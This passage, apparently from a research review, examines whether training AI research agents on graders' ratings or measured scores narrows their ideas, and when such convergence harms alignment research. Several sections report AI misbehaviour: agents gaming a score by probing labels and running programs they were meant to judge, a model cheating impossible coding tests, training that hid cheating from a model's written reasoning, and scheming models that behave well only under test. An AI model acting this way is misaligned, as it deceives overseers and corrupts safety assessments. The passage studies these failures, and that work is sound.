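Models can learn a researcher's taste from ratings, and their ideas then seem to suit that taste somewhat better. Nobody has measured whether the ideas also become more alike. The training experiments cover research in general or the social sciences, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment research.

The closest one is TIGER, in which the two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated the same 2,000 ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the five raters' scores, then used each reward model to train a separate policy.

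### How much taste the raters share

To see whether the reward models had learned individual tastes, Gu and colleagues tested each one on all five raters' scores for 80 requests outside its training data. The table shows how often a reward model put two ideas in the same order as the rater did. Guessing would match the rater's order about 50% of the time.

| Rater to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
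|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77% | 76% | 77% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% | 60% |
| Haiku | 83% | 91% | 92% | 72% | 60% |
| PhD 1 | 67% | 60% | 54% | 77% | 75% |
| PhD 2 | 62% | 53% | 46% | 75% | 80% |

Most of what a reward model learned from one researcher also applied to the other. The model trained on PhD 2's ratings predicted PhD 1's preferences 75% of the time, compared with 77% for PhD 1's own model. The model trained on PhD 1's ratings predicted PhD 2's preferences 75% of the time, compared with 80% for PhD 2's own model. Even these small gaps may be overstated, because Gu and colleagues chose the version of each model that best predicted its own rater's scores on the same 80 requests used for this comparison.

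This agreement could reflect shared taste that averaging can't remove, but some of it must reflect differences in the ideas' quality. Five language models of very different ability each wrote 400 of the ideas, and most competent readers would usually prefer a strong model's idea to a weak one's. TASTE's graders agreed far less, but they saw few weak drafts. The two PhD researchers also seem to come from the same lab, so they may agree more than researchers from rival schools would.

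Reward models trained on the AI raters' scores were much worse at predicting the PhD researchers' preferences. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the PhD researchers gave each idea one score for how much they liked it, while the AI raters gave seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The reward models trained on the AI raters' scores were also given a literature review.

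However, the AI raters had similar preferences. Haiku's reward model predicted Gemini's preferences 91% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemini's own reward model. A developer who used several AI models instead of a human panel might just replace one shared taste with another.

### What the trained policies wrote

Gu and colleagues started every policy from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on 324 requests with the weight of the KL penalty set to zero. Under the amplification formula, nothing in the reward then stops a policy from giving all its probability to the highest-scoring ideas, although a cap on each update and the limited amount of training still restricted how far it could change. With Haiku's reward model, the average score rose from 3.64 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 7.

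In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked for ideas about generating practice environments for AI agents that use tools. Before training, it proposed building a new system with changing conditions and several agents. After training on Haiku's taste, it proposed a controlled comparison of two existing kinds of environment. Haiku's reward model scored the first idea 3.27 and the second 4.64.

The later idea is more specific and easier to test, so it may well be better. But if training moved most proposals from building new systems to comparing existing ones, the policy would have converged on one style of research, and a single example can't show whether that happened.

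On new requests, the PhD researchers preferred their own policy's idea to one by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the policies learned the researchers' taste. The AI raters chose their own policy's ideas over GPT-4.1's in 57% to 68% of comparisons, but this might be because the ideas were better, not because they matched the raters' tastes.

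Comparing the policies with each other is a better test, since they differ mainly in whose ratings they learned from. Gu and colleagues had each AI rater compare ideas from the policy trained on its own ratings with ideas from the other two AI raters' policies, all reworded neutrally. The rater preferred its own policy in all six pairings. The rival policy won between 1 and 11 of the 30 comparisons in each pairing, and 52 of 180 overall.

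The Gemini and Haiku reward models were nearly interchangeable, yet each chose its own policy's idea in 19 of 30 comparisons. Training may have turned a small difference in taste into a visible difference in output, as the formula would predict. However, the combined result of 38 out of 60 is only borderline evidence of any difference, and one training setting was also different for Gemini's policy.

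Gu and colleagues did not run this test with the PhD researchers. If PhD 1 had liked PhD 2's policy as much as their own, that would suggest training mostly captures what they have in common. If each had clearly preferred their own, giving every researcher a personal policy could preserve some variety across a field, even if each policy narrowed.

### What the taste reward added

Gu and colleagues also retrained Terra's policy three times, leaving out a different part of the method each time. Terra then compared the results with the full version on 76 requests:

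| Part left out | Terra preferred the full version |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 (91%) |
| Terra's reward model | 51 of 76 (67%) |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59%) |

The reward model helped the policy write ideas that Terra liked, but leaving out the quality judge did much more damage. Without that judge, the policy probably learned to write ideas that the reward model overrated and Terra didn't like. So training on predicted taste can also move ideas away from what the rater wants. Raters would notice that failure because they would dislike the results, and developers could then fix it. Raters would be less likely to notice ideas drifting toward their own views.

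The result for neutral rewriting is inconclusive, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about 14% of the time. The rewriting model has instructions to remove hype, including unnecessary claims that an idea is "paradigm-shifting", and to leave the scientific content unchanged. Gu and colleagues say someone still needs to check how well it preserves that content.

### Learning from citations and publication records

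A few people's ratings may be idiosyncratic, so other teams have trained models on what whole fields cited or published. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also predicts what reviewers like. They tested whether it could pick the submission with the higher review scores in 611 pairs from ICLR, the machine learning conference, and counted an answer as correct only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the papers. Training raised the accuracy of the larger version of the judge from 76.8% to 88.5%.

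This suggests that citations are not an independent check on reviewers. Citations and reviews may both reflect quality, and a paper that reviewers liked may also get more citations because the conference accepted it. Either way, a model trained on citations would probably inherit some of the biases that reviewers share. The benchmark in *IdeaReward* (2026) combines peer review, citations and expert annotation to reduce the bias from any single source, but this can't reduce biases that all three share.

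One way to predict which paper will get more citations is to pick the one on the more popular topic. Tong and colleagues controlled for this by matching papers closely by topic. Training still improved the judges' accuracy, so the judges had learned more than which topics are popular.

They then used a smaller judge to train policies to write follow-up ideas for published papers. Three AI models, deciding by majority vote, compared each policy's ideas with those of the same model before training. The majority chose the larger policy's ideas for 81.5% of 200 papers and the smaller policy's for 76.5%.

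However, the larger policy also won 73.0% of the time when Tong and colleagues trained it with a judge that had never learned from citations. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what AI judges like in general. Since TIGER's AI raters shared so much taste, agreement among three AI judges is also weak evidence of what human researchers would think of the ideas.

Journal decisions are closer to human grading. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) sorted journals in eight fields into four prestige tiers. They trained models to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch describing only its research question and theory, then tested them on newer papers. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board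 members reached 41.6% by majority vote, not counting ties.

The editors agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But a small model could still learn a pattern from their field's past decisions, much as the calculation for TASTE suggested.

The journals' decisions may reflect more than pooled opinion, though. Gong and colleagues also collected about 21 ratings per pitch from junior researchers, whose majority vote was right only 40.8% of the time. The models must have learned something these readers didn't use, such as which topics the leading journals tend to publish.

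Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant paradigms. This bias might be hard to find by asking a model for its reasons. The models that named a tier without explaining it scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, while one trained to reason first scored 40.3%.

Training on past decisions could also hold a field to outdated standards. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 judged papers from after June 2025 correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers rated too many papers exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. They trained only judges, so their results don't show what a policy would write if it were trained to score well with one.

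### Showing models alignment researchers' ratings

The nearest test with alignment researchers used prompts, not training. Baig and colleagues showed models example ratings and comments from TASTE's graders, then asked them to predict the same graders' preferences on other questions. They compared this with showing the models the graders' instructions, both, or neither. The models predicted this percentage of preferences correctly:

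| Model | Neither | Instructions | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

Adding examples to the instructions helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol and hurt Opus 5, but with only 92 pairs of proposals, most of these differences could be noise.

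The models' explanations are more informative, and they often relied on which techniques a grader seemed to like. For example, one model described a grader called R1 as marking down work that relies heavily on synthetic data and saving rare high scores for security tests on real software and for work on training and model organisms. It then chose the proposal that best fitted this profile.

Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut because they wanted models to learn what makes research good. But the prompt encouraged it by telling the models to predict one grader's taste and not to use their own. R1 may also prefer certain techniques, in which case the shortcut would sometimes give the right answer.

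If a reward model learned the same shortcut, it would push a policy toward R1's favourite techniques, whether or not they suited the question. Pooling ratings would not remove this bias if most graders liked the same technique, such as one common in their research community.

### The missing experiment

None of these teams compared the range of approaches a model proposed before and after training on taste. Tong and colleagues leave the diversity of ideas to future work. No published study appears to have trained a model on alignment researchers' ratings and then measured whether its proposals drift toward the researchers' views. Ratings for such a study exist, and Baig and colleagues share theirs with AI safety researchers on request. Cooper and colleagues have expert ratings of arguments about AI safety, but used the ratings to score models, not to train them.

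Engineering research provides a way to measure the drift. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest improvements to computer code and sorted its ideas into families of methods. On a public benchmark about training a small language model quickly, the most common family's share of ideas rose from 42% to 62% after reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in their analysis, measures of variety changed by only 2% to 8% for wording but by 18% to 29% for methods, so someone who checked only the wording could easily have missed the narrowing.

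The reward in that experiment predicted measured improvements and involved no human taste. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) rewarded ideas for how well they worked when carried out, and 119 of 128 ideas sampled late in training were one of two common ideas. Narrowing after training on human ratings therefore wouldn't prove that the graders' views had caused it, so a study of alignment proposals would need a comparison group.

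For TIGER, Gu and colleagues trained five policies on different raters' tastes, and a version of Terra's policy without any taste reward. If they sorted the proposals from these policies and the original model by approach, they could see how much narrowing the taste reward adds and whether that depends on the rater.

The measurement itself would need only a few hundred proposals from each model. If an unfamiliar approach fell from 16% of proposals before training to 8% afterwards, as in the mildest case of the worked example with a line of approaches, about 260 independent proposals from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Eight proposals for each of TIGER's 76 test requests would make 608, which should be enough even though proposals for the same request resemble each other.

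Choosing the categories would be harder for alignment. They would have to cover a proposal's methods and also its assumptions, such as whether experiments on present models can settle the question. The ratings would also have to come from graders from different schools of thought. Otherwise, a change in the proposals could reflect what the graders know as easily as their loyalty to a school.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals with the work of human research communities and concludes that AI agents fall well short of those communities' taste. This comparison is a useful check on whether agents understand a field, but training agents to score well on it would reward them for proposing what the community already pursues.

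No one carried out the ideas in TIGER or in Tong and colleagues' experiment either, so we don't know whether the ideas raters favoured would have worked. In Si and colleagues' follow-up study, novelty scores for proposals barely predicted those for the finished papers. To find out whether training on taste improves research, someone would have to carry out ideas from both the original and the trained model, including some the graders rejected.

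## Does automated research converge even without human graders?

AI agents that work toward a measured score tend to settle on a few methods even when nobody rates their ideas, so human graders are not the only possible cause of narrowing. But these agents can drop a popular method when another one scores better. Outcome grading, which scores research by a measured result, can therefore reward ideas that human graders might have rejected, though people still choose what to measure.

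None of the experiments below removes human ratings entirely. The models had presumably all gone through ordinary preference training, which can itself make their output less varied.

### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude agents an alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents proposed methods, ran them and submitted the results to a program that returned a score:

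performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result).

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

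Wen and colleagues compared two teams. In one, they gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction, and in the other they gave no directions. To track variety, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were pursuing at each moment:

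entropy = −(sum over families of *p* × log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the share of agents working in a family. If all nine agents work in one family, the entropy is 0 bits. If each works in a different family, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six work in one family, two in another and one in a third, it is about 1.2 bits, which is as varied as 2.3 equally popular families (2^1.2).

The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, including self-training. The agents given different directions kept trying a variety of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

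This comparison involved only one team of each kind. The agents also read each other's findings on a shared forum, so some of the crowding may have come from copying. But Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern during development when they had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were about self-training, although no experiment had yet favoured it. Further sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

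### Following the literature

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a larger experiment on ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy and deception. For each failure, four AI agents first wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five other agents then proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and posted the scores to a leaderboard. Each score combined three to five safety benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them.

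Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure.

That explanation is plausible but untested. One sycophancy team worked without internet access or the survey, but the paper reports only its score, not the variety of its methods. Even that team could still use what Claude remembered of the literature. The experiment's rules also narrowed the choice of methods by limiting each one to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, which made reinforcement learning impractical.

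If the literature causes the convergence, human preferences still influence it indirectly. Researchers chose which methods to develop, and reviewers chose which papers to accept. An agent that starts from the most common published method inherits some of those choices even if nobody grades its work.

However, the agents sometimes changed methods. For jailbreaks and for models that conceal their uncertainty, they began mostly with supervised fine-tuning, then switched to preference optimisation about halfway through because it scored better.

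Some of the convergence may also have been sensible. In a follow-up on sycophancy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner limited which methods agents could use. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. When the agents could also use a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own outputs under better conditions, the figure rose to 18.7%. Without restrictions, it was 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences suggest the agents had good reason to concentrate on self-distillation.

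### Narrow ideas before any feedback

Even without scores, models propose a narrower range of ideas than people do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 ideas from published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They showed the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked each model for a new idea.

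Another model sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used, with seven categories for each. Evenness here is entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means all seven categories are equally common.

| | Human ideas | Nine models' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Main motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
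| Evenness across kinds of gap | 0.93 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Evenness across kinds of method | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Reasoning before answering made Qwen3-8B's ideas less varied. The share motivated by connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Using models from different developers may not add much variety. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash based on the same earlier works resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea.

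The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, and we would expect a single researcher's ideas to vary less than a whole field's. The models were also prompted to find gaps across the papers, which encourages them to connect the papers, though Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other prompts. Still, the difference is large, and it appears before any grader or benchmark has rewarded an idea.

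### How a score narrows the search further

Training on measured results can strengthen these defaults. In one experiment in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, two simple changes to a language model's training code made up 51 of 128 ideas before training and 119 of 128 late in training. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so training favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

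This happens because training rewards the average result, whereas a researcher often cares about the best one. Suppose a simple idea always runs and scores 50, while an ambitious one fails half the time and otherwise scores 69. The ambitious idea averages only 34.5, so training favours the simple one. But a researcher who tried ten such ambitious ideas would have a 99.9% chance of at least one scoring 69. In the experiment, training raised the average score but not the best.

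The search can also narrow without training the model that proposes ideas. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit a program and keep each edit that improves a metric. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the edited lines of code stayed about as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%.

The improvements also became less reliable. By round 300, the gains on the agents' own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate tests. He and colleagues also tried picking edits at random from the model's first-round suggestions. This gained only about half as much as the adaptive search on the metric, but 80% to 98% as much on separate tests. Much of the adaptive search's apparent advantage therefore came from fitting the metric.

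### Attempts to keep the search broad

Giving agents different starting points doesn't always stop them from converging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They started 30 runs from these ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

They also tested whether a team benefits from several human ideas at once. For jailbreaks, they ran seven five-agent teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas started with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits against 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one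 family. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, where different directions preserved variety and raised the score. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions, while the jailbreak agents received specific ideas and could abandon them. Specific ideas also did worse than broad directions in Wen and colleagues' development runs. Or one family of methods may really have been best for jailbreaks. The jailbreak result is better supported because it comes from seven teams of each kind, but neither experiment tested broad and specific directions on both problems.

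A more forceful approach is to reject familiar ideas before the agents can try them. For sycophancy and power-seeking, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran teams of agents that could train a method only if an AI judge with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge had to consider whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably think of the method. Agents could resubmit any number of times.

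The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 and 41. The rise itself means little, since the filter had already removed methods that an AI judge found unsurprising. The effects on safety are more informative:

| | Benchmarks used in the search | Separate behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Better than without the filter | Worse, and barely better than the untrained model |
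| Power-seeking | About the same | Much better |

The behavioural test was Petri, in which an AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour. On this evidence, a novelty filter can find a better method that agents would otherwise miss, but it can also select a method that works only on the benchmarks. Two failures are too few to show which happens more often.

He and colleagues had more consistent success with a milder approach, which favoured underused kinds of edit and rejected edits too similar to recent ones. The share of the agents' gains that carried over to tests kept entirely out of the process rose from 41% to 67%, while gains on the original metric fell by only 1.4%. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, helped very little.

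Variety does not always improve results, however. *FML-bench* (2025) found that when agents used the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a similar finding on a benchmark of machine learning tasks. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no correlation between how widely their agents explored and how well they scored. Their agents made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of each run, before most of the convergence, but early improvements are usually easier to find.

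### What a measured score can reward

The best argument for outcome grading is that an idea can score well even if a researcher expected it to fail. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had chosen between written proposals, they might have rejected some of those directions before anyone tried them.

The researchers describe one successful method as alien. It keeps the training examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model already groups similar texts. It recovered 75% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for the best method they had tuned by hand. A grader who found this method strange would have had little reason to rate it highly, but a measured score does not depend on whether the method seems natural.

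Outcome grading can also test a researcher's judgement without requiring other researchers to agree with it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The tested model described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so the tested model's coding skill had little effect on the comparison.

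The score was based on how much computing time a model needed to match a human expert. For example, if the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

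On four of the *TasteVal* tasks, Opus 5's multiplier was 1.12, so it was about as efficient as the best human attempts. On TASTE, however, it did little better than chance at predicting researchers' preferences. A model can apparently be good at choosing experiments without sharing researchers' preferences. But the benchmarks test different skills, since *TasteVal* gives the model a problem to solve, while TASTE's graders also judged whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

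Rewarding results also did not lead to very original research. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to compare 540 AI submissions with the literature and found none with a new structural component. Most of the more efficient runs combined published parts. Of the human experts' submissions, 72% combined published parts and none contained a new one. This may reflect the use of short tasks with a clear score more than the limits of AI, since a good combination of known techniques was enough to do well.

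### People still choose the score

With a measured score, people choose the measure instead of judging the ideas. Sometimes the measure also records people's opinions. For example, the chat dataset in the weak-to-strong experiment drew on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain people's preferences between chatbot answers. The program could check whether a method recovered those preferences, but not whether the preferences were right.

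The choice of benchmarks also affects whether a method does anything useful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had one team work on prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. When they scored the team on a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so it made the model worse on one of them. Using several benchmarks makes this kind of failure less likely, but someone still has to choose them.

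Someone also has to decide which side effects are unacceptable. In another run, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected it under their rule against excessive refusal because it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission they accepted scored 21.6, less than half as high.

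Agents can also raise a score without doing the research. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. On a coding task, agents were supposed to judge programs from a weaker model's labels, but they ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Human graders might catch such tricks by reading the method, so outcome grading still benefits from some human review.

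Even a genuine improvement may not carry over to the setting where it is needed. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training and gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents' ideas often rely on features of a particular dataset or model.

Outcome grading is therefore most useful when people can agree on a good test before they see the methods, and much less useful for problems that no benchmark covers. Models may do so well on benchmarked problems partly because those problems have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. But in almost every run the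 model had to build its own tests, and choosing them required the kind of judgement that a ready-made score had made unnecessary.

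## When would convergence on graders' views do harm?

Convergence does the most harm when graders share a mistaken assumption and nobody can discover the mistake before relying on the research. This is a risk in some alignment research, but experiments can correct mistakes in much of the rest.

### Errors that graders miss

Bowkis and colleagues describe how convergence could end in disaster. They imagine a series of AI agents in which each generation does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe to use. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

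Part of the argument is that training on approval removes the mistakes that graders notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 90 contain an obvious error and 10 a subtle one. Graders catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 82 flawed papers and miss 18. If training then eliminates the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, graders catch one flawed paper and miss nine.

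The research has improved, since only half as many errors get past the graders. But graders also find about 99% fewer errors, so anyone who judges the research by that number will trust it too much. Training could also make subtle errors more common if they help a paper look convincing. If there were 30 subtle errors instead of 10, graders would miss 27, more than they missed before training.

Models already try to pass checks without doing the work. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given an impossible coding task. People can catch most such tricks in code, but a fuzzy task may have no test that exposes them.

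The errors that graders miss would probably favour their views. Mahoney's reviewers missed the impossible group sizes in his manuscript about 2.6 times as often when they agreed with the result, though his experiment was small.

Graders would miss some errors that have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Few people would make this mistake, so few graders would look for it.

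### Ten studies and one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest an agent is not scheming but rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

For example, suppose a model passes ten safety studies that share an assumption. If the assumption holds, a safe model passes each study with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4. If it fails, safe and unsafe models both pass each study with probability 0.8. Before seeing the results, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

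If the reader is certain of the assumption, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, because 0.8/0.4 = 2. Ten passes give odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If the reader is only 80% sure of the assumption, the probability of ten passes is

safe model: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

unsafe model: 0.8 × 0.4^10 + 0.2 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0216

The odds are therefore only about 5 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 17% instead of 0.1%. More studies of the same kind would hardly help:

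| Studies, all passed | Odds if certain of the assumption | Odds if 95% sure | Odds if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 19.6 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | About a million to 1 | 20.0 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

The odds cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption fails, which is 1/0.2 = 5 in the last column. The example is extreme because a failed assumption makes the studies useless. If it only weakened them, so that an unsafe model passed each one with probability 0.6, a reader who was 80% sure of the assumption would end up with odds of about 83 to 1, still far below 1,024 to 1.

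Studies that rely on a different assumption help much more. Suppose five of the ten studies rely on the first assumption and five on another, which is also 80% likely to hold, independently of the first. Each group gives odds of 4.4 to 1, so together they give about 20 to 1. Even if the reader thought the second assumption only 50% likely to hold, the combined odds would be 8.6 to 1. Splitting the studies gives better odds than running all ten on the first assumption if the second is more than about 11% likely to hold.

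Graders who rate proposals one at a time would miss this benefit. On its own, a passed study multiplies the odds by 1.67 if its assumption is 80% likely to hold and by 1.33 if it is 50% likely. A grader with accurate beliefs would therefore always prefer studies with the likelier assumption, and training on those ratings would push a policy toward proposing only those. So convergence can do harm even if the graders are unbiased and right about each proposal, because the value of a study depends on which other studies exist.

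A careful reader could allow for shared assumptions, but only after finding them. Bowkis and colleagues trace these assumptions to the agents' common training, biases that reviewers share, and common methods and concepts. A reader can easily see that two papers used the same technique for reading a model's internal states, but would find it much harder to see that both came from agents whose reward model overrated the same kind of argument.

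People might instead protect themselves by discounting all AI-written research. If they gave a thousand papers the weight of ten, they would be less likely to approve a dangerous model by mistake. But they would also stay close to what they already believed and lose most of the benefit of automating the research.

### A second try

Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues recount that physicists abandoned this idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The delay was tolerable because the mistake put nobody in danger.

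An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake, and alignment researchers may not get a chance to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making models more capable, where a failed training run wastes time and money but researchers can try again.

The harm therefore depends heavily on which mistake graders share. If they think a safe method is dangerous, developers lose time and perhaps a useful model. The harm could be irreversible if graders instead think a dangerous method is safe and training steers agents away from studies that would show otherwise.

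This argument applies less to present models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods at low risk on systems weaker than humans, and that misbehaviour in these systems is often easy to catch. Using these systems could still reveal that a consensus about them is mistaken. The danger is that researchers keep the consensus when they move to models that can do much more damage.

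Carlsmith also argues that experiments can be useful even though nobody can safely run the most important one, giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over. People often predict behaviour in situations they have not tested. For example, before handing his acquaintance Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. But he agrees that the evidence would be much weaker if an AI deliberately behaved well during tests.

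### What experiments can correct

Graders' mistakes matter less when an experiment or a proof can settle the question. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such work, even when it requires new concepts. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so he does not count it as conceptual research.

Researchers can check much alignment work in the same way. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the model's cheating without removing it. A grader who expected the training to work could learn otherwise from the result, provided someone ran the experiment. Such experiments are also faster than those in biology, because researchers can inspect and change a model directly.

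Researchers can't yet test other alignment work this way. It includes overall safety strategies, theories of how AI might become dangerous, and proposals for supervising systems that don't exist. Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will take a lot of this work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major advances in it. Even then, someone would have to combine the experimental results into a judgement about risk, a task he considers partly conceptual.

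Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive models and about supervision that were once purely theoretical. If graders had rejected those ideas for lack of evidence, they could have delayed the experiments that later tested them.

Experts can be wrong even about questions with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that specialists had already solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A developer who had used the original solutions to grade Astra during training would have penalised it for correct answers.

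The specialists could find their errors because they could redo the calculations, and Astra's disagreement gave them a reason to look. If a model had learned to make the same errors, its answers would have matched theirs and nobody would have checked. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists who audit benchmarks check the question and its reference solution before they blame a model for a wrong answer. Graders of an alignment strategy have no reference solution to check, so when they disagree with an agent, they are less likely to find out who is wrong.

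Some critics think the main danger lies in how researchers frame a problem, because an experiment can only test the question they chose. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks priced mortgage securities with models that estimated how often loans would default together. The estimates came from years when house prices had mostly risen, and more tests on data from those years would not have exposed the problem. Similarly, some airliners flew into the ground while the autopilot was working as designed. The designers had checked that it met its specification, but specialists in human error had to ask whether the crew understood what the autopilot was doing.

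Carlsmith points out that rival interpretations of an experiment often make further predictions, which researchers can test. This helps once someone has suggested a rival interpretation, but graders can't tell from a proposal alone whether it leaves out something nobody has thought of. If agents learn from these graders' ratings to stop questioning the usual framing, the experiments that could correct it may never happen.

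### What happens when a leading scientist dies

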